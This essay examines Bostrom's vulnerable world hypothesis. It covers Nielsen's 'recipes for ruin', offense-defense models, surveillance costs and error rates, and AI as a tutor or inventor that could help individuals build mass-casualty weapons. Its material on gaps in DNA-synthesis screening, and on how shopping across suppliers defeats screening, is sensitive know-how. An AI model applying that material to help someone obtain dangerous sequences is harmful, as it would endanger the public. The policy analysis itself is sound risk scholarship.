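Nielsen also found that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. One kilotonne is a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost roughly $50,000 at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. By one published estimate, the American B83 hydrogen bomb cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the equivalent electricity because its energy is already stored in atomic nuclei. Energy costs therefore do not rule out cheap mass destruction. But this does not suggest that a cheap method exists, since the hard part is releasing the energy, and there may be no cheap way to do that.

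### Why it might not have happened already

Bostrom's version of easy nukes requires physics different from ours. Nielsen wanted an example that might be possible in this universe, so he imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin layer of inert oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. If somebody produced a little oxygen and an intense spark, the fire could spread across the sand and consume everything it reached. The inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry even to suspect this, but starting the fire would then be trivial. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry.

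An obvious objection is that lightning or a meteorite would have set the planet alight long before anyone lived there. People use the same reasoning to argue that Earth is safe, because if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance and nobody would be here. Nielsen's example is ice-nine, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules have been colliding for billions of years without producing it, so it is presumably impossible.

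Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred by chance. For example, if each of 100 molecules could take ten positions, they would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Even if every water molecule in the oceans had started a new trial a trillion times a second since the Earth formed, there would have been fewer than 10⁷⁷ trials. A person who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising arrangements instead of searching at random. Nielsen does not think that ice-nine is likely, but he argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from a search guided by understanding, and hardly ever from chance.

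This is a good reply for anything that requires pure materials or a long series of exact steps. It is weaker for simple things, which have occurred naturally many times. Molecules also tend to settle into stable arrangements, and ice-nine would have to be very stable, so if it were possible it would be more likely to have formed already than a random arrangement would. Past survival is least informative about substances that hardly occur in nature. Bostrom's example is chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that destroy ozone and are also powerful greenhouse gases. He imagines a world in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was severe but delayed. People in that world could not have learned of the danger from the history of life.

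Learning from survival is also difficult because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. This matters much less for devastation as Bostrom defines it, because if 15 percent of humanity had died in such an event, the other 85 percent could have recorded it. The absence of any such record is evidence about the inventions people have made so far.

A recipe could also exist without anyone ever finding it. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many to search. This weakens Bostrom's assumption that continued research would eventually find a black ball. Faster research would make a discovery more likely. In a later essay, quoted in Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), Nielsen warns that superintelligent machines might quickly find recipes that would otherwise have taken centuries.

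Nielsen came to think that the existence of such recipes depends on the rest of the world as well as on the laws of physics and the current level of technology, which he at first thought were the only factors. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on how well existing immune systems can fight it. A ball in the urn can therefore change color, and people can sometimes change it on purpose by building defenses.

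### Whether defense could keep up

A vulnerability closes when people can afford adequate protection against it. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance, and often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio may change as both sides spend more.

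In one of their models, a computer system has *N* security flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If both sides increase their efforts equally, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With ten flaws, for example, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten.

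They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one can cover the whole border. Four conditions together are enough to produce it:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a point that is too weakly protected.
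- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it gets through anywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because interceptors could get in one another's way even if the supply were unlimited. If each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its missile, and the defender launches *D* interceptors against *A* missiles, the share of missiles that gets through is (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*). With two interceptors per missile, each 90 percent reliable, that share is 1 percent. If the attacker goes from 100 missiles to 10,000 and the defender keeps the same ratio, the number that get through rises from 1 to 100.

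They leave terrorism and pathogens to future work, but their conditions can be applied to both. Easy nukes look at least as bad as the missile case. There may be no way to protect a city from a bomb inside it, so defense would depend entirely on catching the bombers. If the police caught 99 percent of 8,200 attackers, each with one bomb, 82 cities could still be bombed. Attacking would also take far less effort than defending, because a bomber would need only an afternoon, while the defenders would have to watch everywhere at once. Defense against disease is more hopeful, because clean air and vaccines can protect people one at a time, and an epidemic can die out even if some people remain unprotected. But a vaccine works only against particular germs, and an attacker might choose a different one.

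Optimists think that defense usually catches up with offense. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, a forum post, compares fears that the balance will be badly upset to the predictions, at their height in the early 2000s, that declining oil supplies would cause civilization to collapse. The comparison is reasonable if a danger grows slowly enough for people to respond, but it is much less reassuring about a discovery that anyone can use within a week. Others point to the death rate in wars, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because countries may stay at peace for political reasons even when attack is easy.

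### Choosing the order of inventions

If defenses tend to arrive too late, people could try to develop them first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He rejects stopping invention altogether because he considers it unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

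The policy can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of the inventions still matters. Suppose a dangerous technique carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each month until a defense is ready. If the defense takes ten months, the total risk is about 18 percent, and if it takes five, about 10 percent. Scientists sometimes say that somebody else will develop a technology if they don't. Bostrom answers that if their work didn't even change the timing, it would be a waste of effort.

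Among other things, he advises against work on biological weapons and against any method of altering the climate that a random individual could use. He would hesitate to improve DNA synthesis machines. He favors better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programs.

Choosing between technologies in this way requires some idea of which ones are dangerous before anyone develops them. It also does no more than delay the danger if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack keeps the advantage even when technology has advanced about as far as it can. Somebody also has to pay for it, and Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because the benefits go to everyone, including those who do not pay. He suggests that taxes on technologies that harm third parties might help, but regards the general problem as unsolved.

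### Danger without a black ball

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilization could collapse even if every ball in the urn were white or gray. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He compares civilization to a robot exploring a landscape in search of rewards. The robot might fall into a hidden trap, which corresponds to a black ball, or it might dig so much that the ground collapses on top of it.

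If a system needs all its components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With fifty components that each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the system has about a 39 percent chance of failing. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, whereas a traditional one needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow from its neighbors. Hidden connections add to the risk. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car manufacturers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint got pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

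Manheim expects firms to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a firm that collapses bears only its own loss and others bear the rest of the damage. Moderate precautions may even increase the danger, because they make failures rarer, which gives people time to build much more on a weak system before it breaks.

Manheim states the assumptions his hypothesis depends on. New technology must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or communications. Society must not become so rich that it can easily afford ample backups, and weaknesses must remain hard to find. For a complete collapse, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems, and failures must either spread or share a cause. Manheim considers all of these assumptions plausible and at least partly supported by evidence. But needing so many assumptions makes a claim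 of near-certainty harder to support, and computer networks are a partial counterexample, since engineers have designed them to survive expected failures.

Manheim's kind of collapse could happen without an apocalyptic residual, so preventive policing and changing people's motives would not prevent it. Restricting technology and effective global governance might, but he mainly recommends investing in resilience. His hypothesis is compatible with Bostrom's, and the two dangers could make each other worse. In a fragile economy, each ruined city would reduce output elsewhere by more, so fewer attackers could cause the fall in world GDP that counts as devastation.

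### What would change the estimate

The most direct way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists would be to find one, but looking for one would be reckless. Nielsen admits that scientists, including himself, find the puzzle very tempting, and says they should resist it. A reasonable estimate of the odds therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

Such a technology would seem more likely if the kind of data series Hanson asked for showed that the worst attacks by individuals and small groups were becoming deadlier or cheaper. It would also seem more likely if the delay between experts first doing something dangerous and amateurs first repeating it were shrinking, or if there were progress toward making weapons material in small, inexpensive plants. A near miss, in which a few people of modest skill almost caused a catastrophe, would be stronger evidence than any of these.

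Other findings should lower the estimate. Physicists can sometimes rule out a whole class of weapons, such as nuclear bombs made from glass and ordinary metals. Defenses that work against many threats at once, such as air filters that remove any airborne germ, would also lower it, as would evidence that dangerous techniques still require practical skill and a team long after the instructions become public. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest this was true of biological weapons in the 1990s.

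The hypothesis covers every technology that people might ever develop, so reassuring results can lower its estimated probability only one field at a time. But a single discovery could raise that probability almost to certainty within days.

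## What the argument implies for policing and surveillance

If somebody published an easy way to destroy a city, governments would have to stop almost every attacker before he acted. Bostrom goes through the usual ways of preventing crimes and disasters and concludes that most of them would fail against a Type-1 vulnerability. He thinks only constant surveillance of everybody could work in general. He reaches this conclusion by elimination, so it depends on whether he is right to reject the alternatives.

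### Remedies that fall short

Bostrom wants protection against any technology of this kind, including one that nobody has imagined yet. A measure that stopped nine out of ten such technologies would fail this standard, although it would be well worth having.

Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover a secret even if nobody leaks it. Governments also have few legal means of keeping science secret. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it does not cover an inventor who never applies for one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is stricter, treating all information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified until officials declassify it, whoever produced it. American agencies also tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists' debate over whether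 to withhold some results on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom adds that successful suppression might leave no public trace, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

Controlling materials works well for plutonium but would be useless for glass, or for anything that people already have at home when the discovery is made. More caution among researchers would do almost nothing to stop people who intend harm. Assessing risks helps only if somebody acts on the assessment, and an assessment can reveal dangerous information.

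Changing people's motives would protect civilization only if it reached almost everyone in the residual, which Bostrom thinks would take a worldwide re-engineering of human nature. Even if halving the residual is worth more than he allows, it would still leave thousands of people willing to attack. He does see one indirect benefit in smaller changes, since slightly kinder people might cooperate more and support stronger institutions.

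The last alternative is to stop the research. Bostrom rejects a general halt but favors giving up especially dangerous lines of work. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think he and like-minded writers underrate this remedy because they assume dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. Cremer and Kemp ask why carefully speeding up some technologies and slowing down others should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They give the example of weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research.

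The example shows that states can give up a weapon, but easy nukes would be much harder to ban. Lengthening a monsoon took a military campaign, which a treaty binding a few governments can prevent. No treaty can ban a discovery before anyone knows what it is. Still, if bans could cover the few fields where such a discovery is most likely, there would be much less reason to watch everybody.

### Why catching every offender is not enough

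Punishment prevents crime by discouraging potential offenders and by imprisoning those who have offended so that they cannot do it again. Neither would stop an attacker who does not care about the penalty from destroying a first city.

Suppose that 100 people in every million would destroy a city if they expected to get away with it, and that the certainty of arrest would deter 99 of those 100. Deterrence would then cut the number of attackers worldwide from 820,000 to 8,200. But the remaining 8,200 would still set off their bombs, even if the police arrested all of them afterward.

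Since no penalty can deter people in the apocalyptic residual, the police would have to stop them while they were preparing an attack. Whether they could depends on how long the preparations take and how easily the police can distinguish them from innocent activities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates an extreme form of preventive policing with an imaginary system called the "High-tech Panopticon". The name refers to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

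Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In the few cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

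People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Machines and people both monitor the officers. Encryption would not hide anything from the system, because the cameras would record whatever people typed or read. Bostrom deliberately gave the system Orwellian-sounding names as a reminder of the other uses a government might find for it.

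In one variant, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least 10 percent of them find it suspicious. If each citizen has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent scene, independently of the others, the vote would clear about 97 percent of innocent people. Voting would also be a lot of work, since everyone on Earth would have to vote about once every ten days if the software flagged one person in a thousand each day.

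For the most destructive technologies, the surveillance system would have to cover the whole world. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one unwatched country would leave everyone at risk. Bostrom compares a state that refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore thinks some Type-1 vulnerabilities would also require global governance strong enough to make every state join.

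### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the price of the surveillance system fell to around $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He does not estimate what the price would be.

This is true if world GDP is measured at purchasing-power parity, which allows for the lower prices of many goods and services in poor countries, but false at market exchange rates. The world had about 7.65 billion people in 2018, so the total cost would have been about $1.07 trillion a year. That is about 0.8 percent of world GDP at purchasing-power parity (roughly $130 trillion) and about 1.2 percent at market rates (roughly $86 trillion). For the claim to hold at market rates, the price would have to fall to about $112 per person.

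Neither measure is clearly right, because cameras and computer chips sell at world prices while officers earn local wages. The difference hardly matters for a system that nobody has built. More importantly, the burden would be very uneven. In a country that produces $1,000 per person per year, $140 is 14 percent of output per person, so rich countries would have to pay for surveillance in poor ones.

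The budget also limits how much of the watching people could do. If an officer cost $20,000 a year and the equipment were free, $140 per head would pay for one officer per 143 people. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about four officers, so only one would be on duty for about every 600 people, and software would have to do nearly all the watching.

Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That calculation does not include the loss of privacy.

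### How many innocent people it would catch

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter if this would prevent another attack. He also imagines a government jailing anyone who, according to "unreliable indicators", had a greater than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The two figures are consistent, since if everyone in jail had exactly a 1 percent chance, there would be 99 innocent prisoners for each plotter.

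Police would need a remarkably accurate test to jail only a hundred innocent people for each plotter they catch, even though that ratio sounds careless. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and a test catches a share *s* of plotters and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. Police who jail everyone the test flags would then jail about 1,000,000 × *f*/*s* innocent people for each plotter. For a ratio of a hundred to one, *f* has to be 1 in 10,000 if the test catches every plotter, or 1 in 20,000 if it catches only half of them.

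If one person in a million is a plotter, jailing everyone flagged by a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate would imprison 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. Worldwide, that would be 82 million innocent prisoners, compared with 820,000 under the policy of jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. That policy would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which unreliable indicators would be very unlikely to achieve.

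The test also has to stay accurate when the authorities repeat it. If they made a fresh decision about everyone each day, with a daily error rate of 1 in 10,000, an innocent person would have about a 3.6 percent chance of being jailed within a year. To keep the yearly rate at 1 in 10,000, the daily rate would have to be about 1 in 3.65 million.

The ratio would be worse if only one person in 100 million were a plotter, which is also consistent with the record of past attackers. A test with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then jail 10,000 innocent people for each plotter, and the public might be much less willing to accept it.

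False alarms would do far less harm in the Panopticon, because the usual response to one is a question from an officer. It would be annoying but tolerable if 82 million people a year had to explain what they were doing with a battery. Bostrom also suggests milder policies, such as making only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear tags, or barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment. With easy nukes, it would be hard to keep suspects from the equipment because it is in every house, and a list would miss people who had only recently become dangerous.

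The system could also fail by missing plotters. If police caught 99 percent of 8,200 bombers and each remaining bomb killed a million people, the death toll would stay below the threshold for devastation. A pathogen that could kill billions would require far better policing. With the same number of attackers, and assuming every one the police missed succeeded, they could miss no more than about 1 in 82,000 to keep the chance of catastrophe near 10 percent.

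### Building it in advance

Bostrom thinks it might be too late if people wait for a clear danger before accepting this kind of surveillance, as most would presumably prefer to do. He imagines a blogger uploading an explanation of how anyone could use a paper that a leading laboratory published last week to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have days or hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, even after the public had agreed to it.

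He therefore suggests developing the capacity early and using very little of it until an emergency. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could "prove too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

If the warning time is a few hours, people would already have to be wearing the standby system's tags or have its sensors in their homes, because there would be no time to distribute them from warehouses. They would also have to trust that the government had switched the devices off. Building the system in advance would save years, but someone would still have to train the software to recognize a weapon that nobody had known about the day before.

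### Lasting tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help a despotic government defeat every rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. People who felt they were always on the record might become bland and cautious. A world government would create a further danger, because if the wrong group captured it, no rival state would be left to show that another system works better.

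His choice of threshold strengthens this objection. Civilization could recover from devastation, but a worldwide tyranny that detected every plot against it might be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future could reasonably accept a considerable risk of devastation to avoid a smaller risk of permanent tyranny.

Bostrom replies that declining to build the system would not remove the risk of tyranny. Frightened governments might build a worse system in a crisis, and a careful project begun in calm times could make that less likely. This is plausible if the careful system replaces the reckless one, but a panicked government might take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Bostrom also thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

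### Emergency powers and who gets them

Cremer and Kemp object that an authoritarian state could gain control of Bostrom's system, and that nobody should assume the public accepts this risk. An earlier version of their work, Cremer and Kemp (2021), lists the dangers of exceptional measures among the general challenges for people who study existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp call a government's tendency to answer a threat by asserting its own authority the "Stomp Reflex". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Nuclear weapons had a similar effect. The threat of sudden war became the justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack, and for much greater secrecy in the military and intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this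 secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but governments that rely heavily on emergency powers may also be less competent or less prepared, which could explain the additional deaths. Either side can cite the Patriot Act, which shows how quickly fear produces sweeping powers. That is a reason to distrust such powers, and also a reason to design any necessary system before people are afraid.

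Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, make a related objection using securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. Unlike an ordinary threat, such as an army at the border, a risk can be distant and uncertain, and the authorities can never show that it has gone away. Hobson and Corry worry that if mere risks justify emergency measures, the measures will spread into everything. They think a small international security elite might end up running them in humanity's name without having been chosen to do so.

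This danger is real, but the risk of mass destruction may be real too. In the easy-nukes world, governments would be responding to the destruction of cities when they took exceptional measures. The objection is stronger in the actual world, where nobody has found such a technology.

### Dangerous people inside the state

Bostrom's remedy protects society from individuals by giving governments more power. That power could make members of the apocalyptic residual more dangerous if they work for those governments.

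One concern is that an officer could belong to the residual. With one officer per 10,000 people, the world would need 820,000 officers. If one person in a million belongs to the residual and officers are typical of the population, there is about a 56 percent chance that at least one officer does. Such an officer could ignore an alarm, or learn from the system how attackers get caught. Bostrom proposes having machines and other people watch the officers. This should work fairly well against a single bad officer, but not against the people who run the whole system.

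Luke Kemp thinks the people in charge are the main danger. His BBC article, "Agents of doom", traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all to "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted in a notice by CSER, a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk. In remarks in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames a very small number of rich and secretive groups, such as the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He denies that the threats come from human nature or from humanity as a whole.

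Kemp is right about nuclear weapons so far, since only states have built them. But this does not refute the easy-nukes argument, which concerns what would happen if a person could build one without an institution. Most of the dangers he describes are Type-2 vulnerabilities, in which powerful or numerous actors follow ordinary incentives.

A stronger objection to the remedy, which Bostrom concedes, is that better domestic surveillance might well make Type-2a dangers worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. A world that built the Panopticon to stop lone bombers could be more likely to suffer a great-power war. Whether it would be safer overall depends on which danger is larger, and so far only states have had the means to devastate civilization.

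### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom says that the argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that counts in favor but that other reasons can outweigh. He doesn't judge whether these measures would be good on balance, so some critics overstate his claim when they describe him as simply advocating mass surveillance. He says very little about the drawbacks, an omission Hanson criticized, but warns readers not to infer that he considers them weak.

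He also says that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 5 percent chance should therefore find the reason about a tenth as strong as someone who gives it a 50 percent chance would.

The argument supports giving police only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. It does not support surveillance of political dissent, and it gives little support to surveillance against ordinary terrorism, since even the September 11 attacks were tiny compared with the devastation of a civilization. But a camera that can recognize a bomb can also recognize a banned book, and the argument includes no method for building a system that can recognize only the bomb.

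### Narrower measures

Bostrom suggests starting with partial protection in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, above all biotechnology. Governments could screen the staff of certain laboratories, track important materials and equipment, and require suppliers to check who their customers are. They could also protect whistleblowers and require licenses for amateur genetic engineering. Funders and ethics committees could ask whether a project's results would help unskilled people carry out an attack.

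He would also prefer that laboratories order synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying their own synthesis machines. The number of companies matters because a person refused by one can try another. If each company independently catches 99 percent of dangerous orders, a person who tries ten has about a 10 percent chance of getting an order through, and a person who tries a hundred has about a 63 percent chance. A few companies that told one another about refused orders would do much better.

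These measures affect thousands of specialists instead of billions of people, so they avoid most of the objections to the Panopticon. But they would work only until amateurs could use the technique at home, and they would not protect against a danger from an unexpected field.

For broader surveillance, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate decision. Suppose there are five parties, each with a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that all are corrupt is 1 in 100,000, but the system fails in about 23 percent of emergencies because at least one party is unreachable. If any three are enough, it fails in about one in 860 emergencies,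 but the chance that three or more are corrupt rises to nearly 1 percent. These figures assume that the parties are independent, and the safeguard would be worthless if a dictator could appoint all five. Bostrom suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to such a system, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could increase liberty. He finds Bostrom's proposal alarming and suspects there are other solutions, but he thinks the idea shouldn't be rejected automatically. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

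Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen. He is surprised by how little harm such companies seem to have done to individuals, and this gives him some hope. He does not offer them as a model, and he notes that Apple has no power of life and death over him. That weakens the comparison considerably, because the police would enforce Bostrom's system.

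Nielsen also points out that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, seldom shared the work among organizations with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. But he also says surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which would make competition hard to arrange. He thinks the messaging app Signal shows what can happen when the people in charge put users first. But Signal protects its users largely by collecting very little about them, and a system that had to detect someone building a bomb in a kitchen could not do the same.

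## Whether AI makes mass destruction easy for individuals

Bostrom's examples of technologies that could let individuals cause mass destruction are nuclear and biological. He treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a danger in the hands of states and companies, and as a tool for the police. Other writers have since argued that AI, like the glass and battery in his story, could give ordinary people a power that only experts have had.

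### AI in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom lists AI among future technologies that might give states a reason to attack first, along with biological weapons, drone swarms and atomically precise manufacturing (assembling objects molecule by molecule). He says more about the race to build superintelligent machines, which tempts developers to neglect safety. He adds in a note that AI, drones and better sensors threaten to weaken nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. In another note, he writes that a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers could kill much of his own population without causing a revolt or wrecking the economy, although in many such cases the ruler would also have less reason to do so.

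All these cases are Type-2a dangers, in which powerful actors respond to incentives, so they don't require an apocalyptic residual. AI is also part of Bostrom's remedy, since software does most of the monitoring in the High-tech Panopticon.

In Bostrom's framework, AI could also contribute to a Type-1 vulnerability without being a weapon itself. Such a vulnerability depends on the overlap between people willing to cause mass destruction and people able to, and AI could enlarge that overlap. Bostrom expects that a dangerous new technique might take several years to become simple enough for an average person, and he hopes society would use those years to prepare. If AI could guide an amateur through the expert's version, society would lose much of that time. AI would then mainly make technologies already drawn from the urn more dangerous, rather than being a black ball itself.

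### AI as a tutor

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that AI could make mass destruction easy for individuals. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He published the essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

Amodei's section on destructive misuse starts from Bill Joy's warning about individuals. It uses none of Bostrom's terms, but the reasoning is very similar. Amodei accepts that people with the skill to release a plague seldom have the motive, but he fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would remove this protection by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He is less concerned about AI providing facts that anyone can look up than about it patiently guiding someone over weeks or months, as technical support might guide a person who cannot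 fix his own computer.

He also explains why he worries about small actors here but about large ones when the danger is a seizure of power. Seizing power requires overcoming everybody else, whereas causing destruction only requires a weapon that is much harder to defend against than to use. Small actors are therefore the main concern here, because they are the most numerous. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities.

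One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with the idea that skilled people rarely want to kill. Amodei replies that if an attack requires great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however rare the motive is among them. Suppose 10 million people have the skills for some attack, and one in 10 million of them would carry it out, compared with one in a million of everybody else. We should expect one person to be both willing and able, and that person would be skilled even though skilled people are ten times less likely to be willing. If everyone acquired the skills, we should expect about 8,200 such people.

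The result in the example depends heavily on how many unskilled people would attack if they could. Amodei writes that there are "potentially a large number" of them, but neither he nor Bostrom has a count.

### AI as an inventor

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe another way the same danger could arise. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that, with better algorithms and other refinements included, the best models have been improving as if the computing power used to train them grew more than thirtyfold a year.

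They expect the results to include cheaper and more flexible gene synthesis, and a general fall in the expertise and resources needed to engineer biological weapons. They write that without very substantial preparation, a single release of a future pathogen could kill most people on Earth. Their passage on destructive technologies doesn't use Bostrom's vocabulary, but in his terms, humanity would be drawing balls from the urn about ten times as fast, while its institutions would still need as long as before to react to each one.

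AI might speed up work on defenses less than work on weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation than in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. An attacker could skip some of the slowest work that a vaccine maker has to do, such as showing that the product is safe.

But most of their argument concerns states. When they explain why new weapons might be used, they describe a country that strikes before its rival can build a missile shield or pull ahead. These are Type-2a dangers. They come closest to the apocalyptic residual in a passage on blackmail, where they suggest that engineered pathogens would be powerful tools for groups "unhinged enough to credibly threaten to use them".

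They also warn that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They allot each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimeters but miscalculate its volume as 16 cubic centimeters instead of 32. With the correct figure, 8.2 billion drones would just about fill the hangar they describe. The more important obstacle is manufacturing that many drones, which no individual could do unless machines ran the factories.

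Amodei also gives an example of AI as an inventor. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. It is possible that nothing alive today could digest them, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. The scientists thought someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI model far more capable than any in early 2026 might shorten that time, though he stresses how uncertain both the creation of mirror life and its effects are.

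Researchers can test whether existing AI models can teach people well enough to make existing weapons, but judging whether AI will invent new weapons requires forecasts about machines that do not exist yet.

### What the argument has to show

To establish a Type-1 vulnerability, the argument about AI as a tutor needs five premises:

1. There is a weapon that a person or small group could make, and it could kill on a large enough scale.
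2. Most people who would use it are held back by a lack of skill.
3. AI can make up for that lack.
4. Enough people would want to use the weapon and would keep working on it until it was finished.
5. AI companies, suppliers, the police and public health measures would fail to stop them.

On the first premise, Amodei claims less than Bostrom's definition requires. He fears an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Reaching Bostrom's death toll for devastation would take 123 attacks that each killed 10 million people. So Amodei could be right about the danger even if the world has no Type-1 vulnerability. The future pathogen that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would easily meet the threshold, if someone could make it.

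The second premise groups several obstacles together. An attacker needs advice about what to do, materials and equipment he can get without alerting anyone, the hands-on skill to carry out the work, and a way to deliver the weapon. A chatbot most obviously helps with advice.

If all four stages must succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the four chances. Suppose each is 10 percent. Then one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and perfect advice would raise this to one in 1,000. Removing an obstacle that people already get past with probability *p* multiplies the overall chance by at most 1/*p*. But help that doubled the chance at every stage would multiply the total by 16. An assistant that is moderately useful at every stage could therefore be more dangerous than one that gives flawless advice and nothing else.

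By Amodei's definition, "powerful AI" could order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a system could help someone overcome obstacles that would remain if they had only a chatbot to answer their questions.

Some of those obstacles are already weaker than they should be. In early 2026 the United States had no federal rule requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening as an addition to AI safeguards, not a replacement for them.

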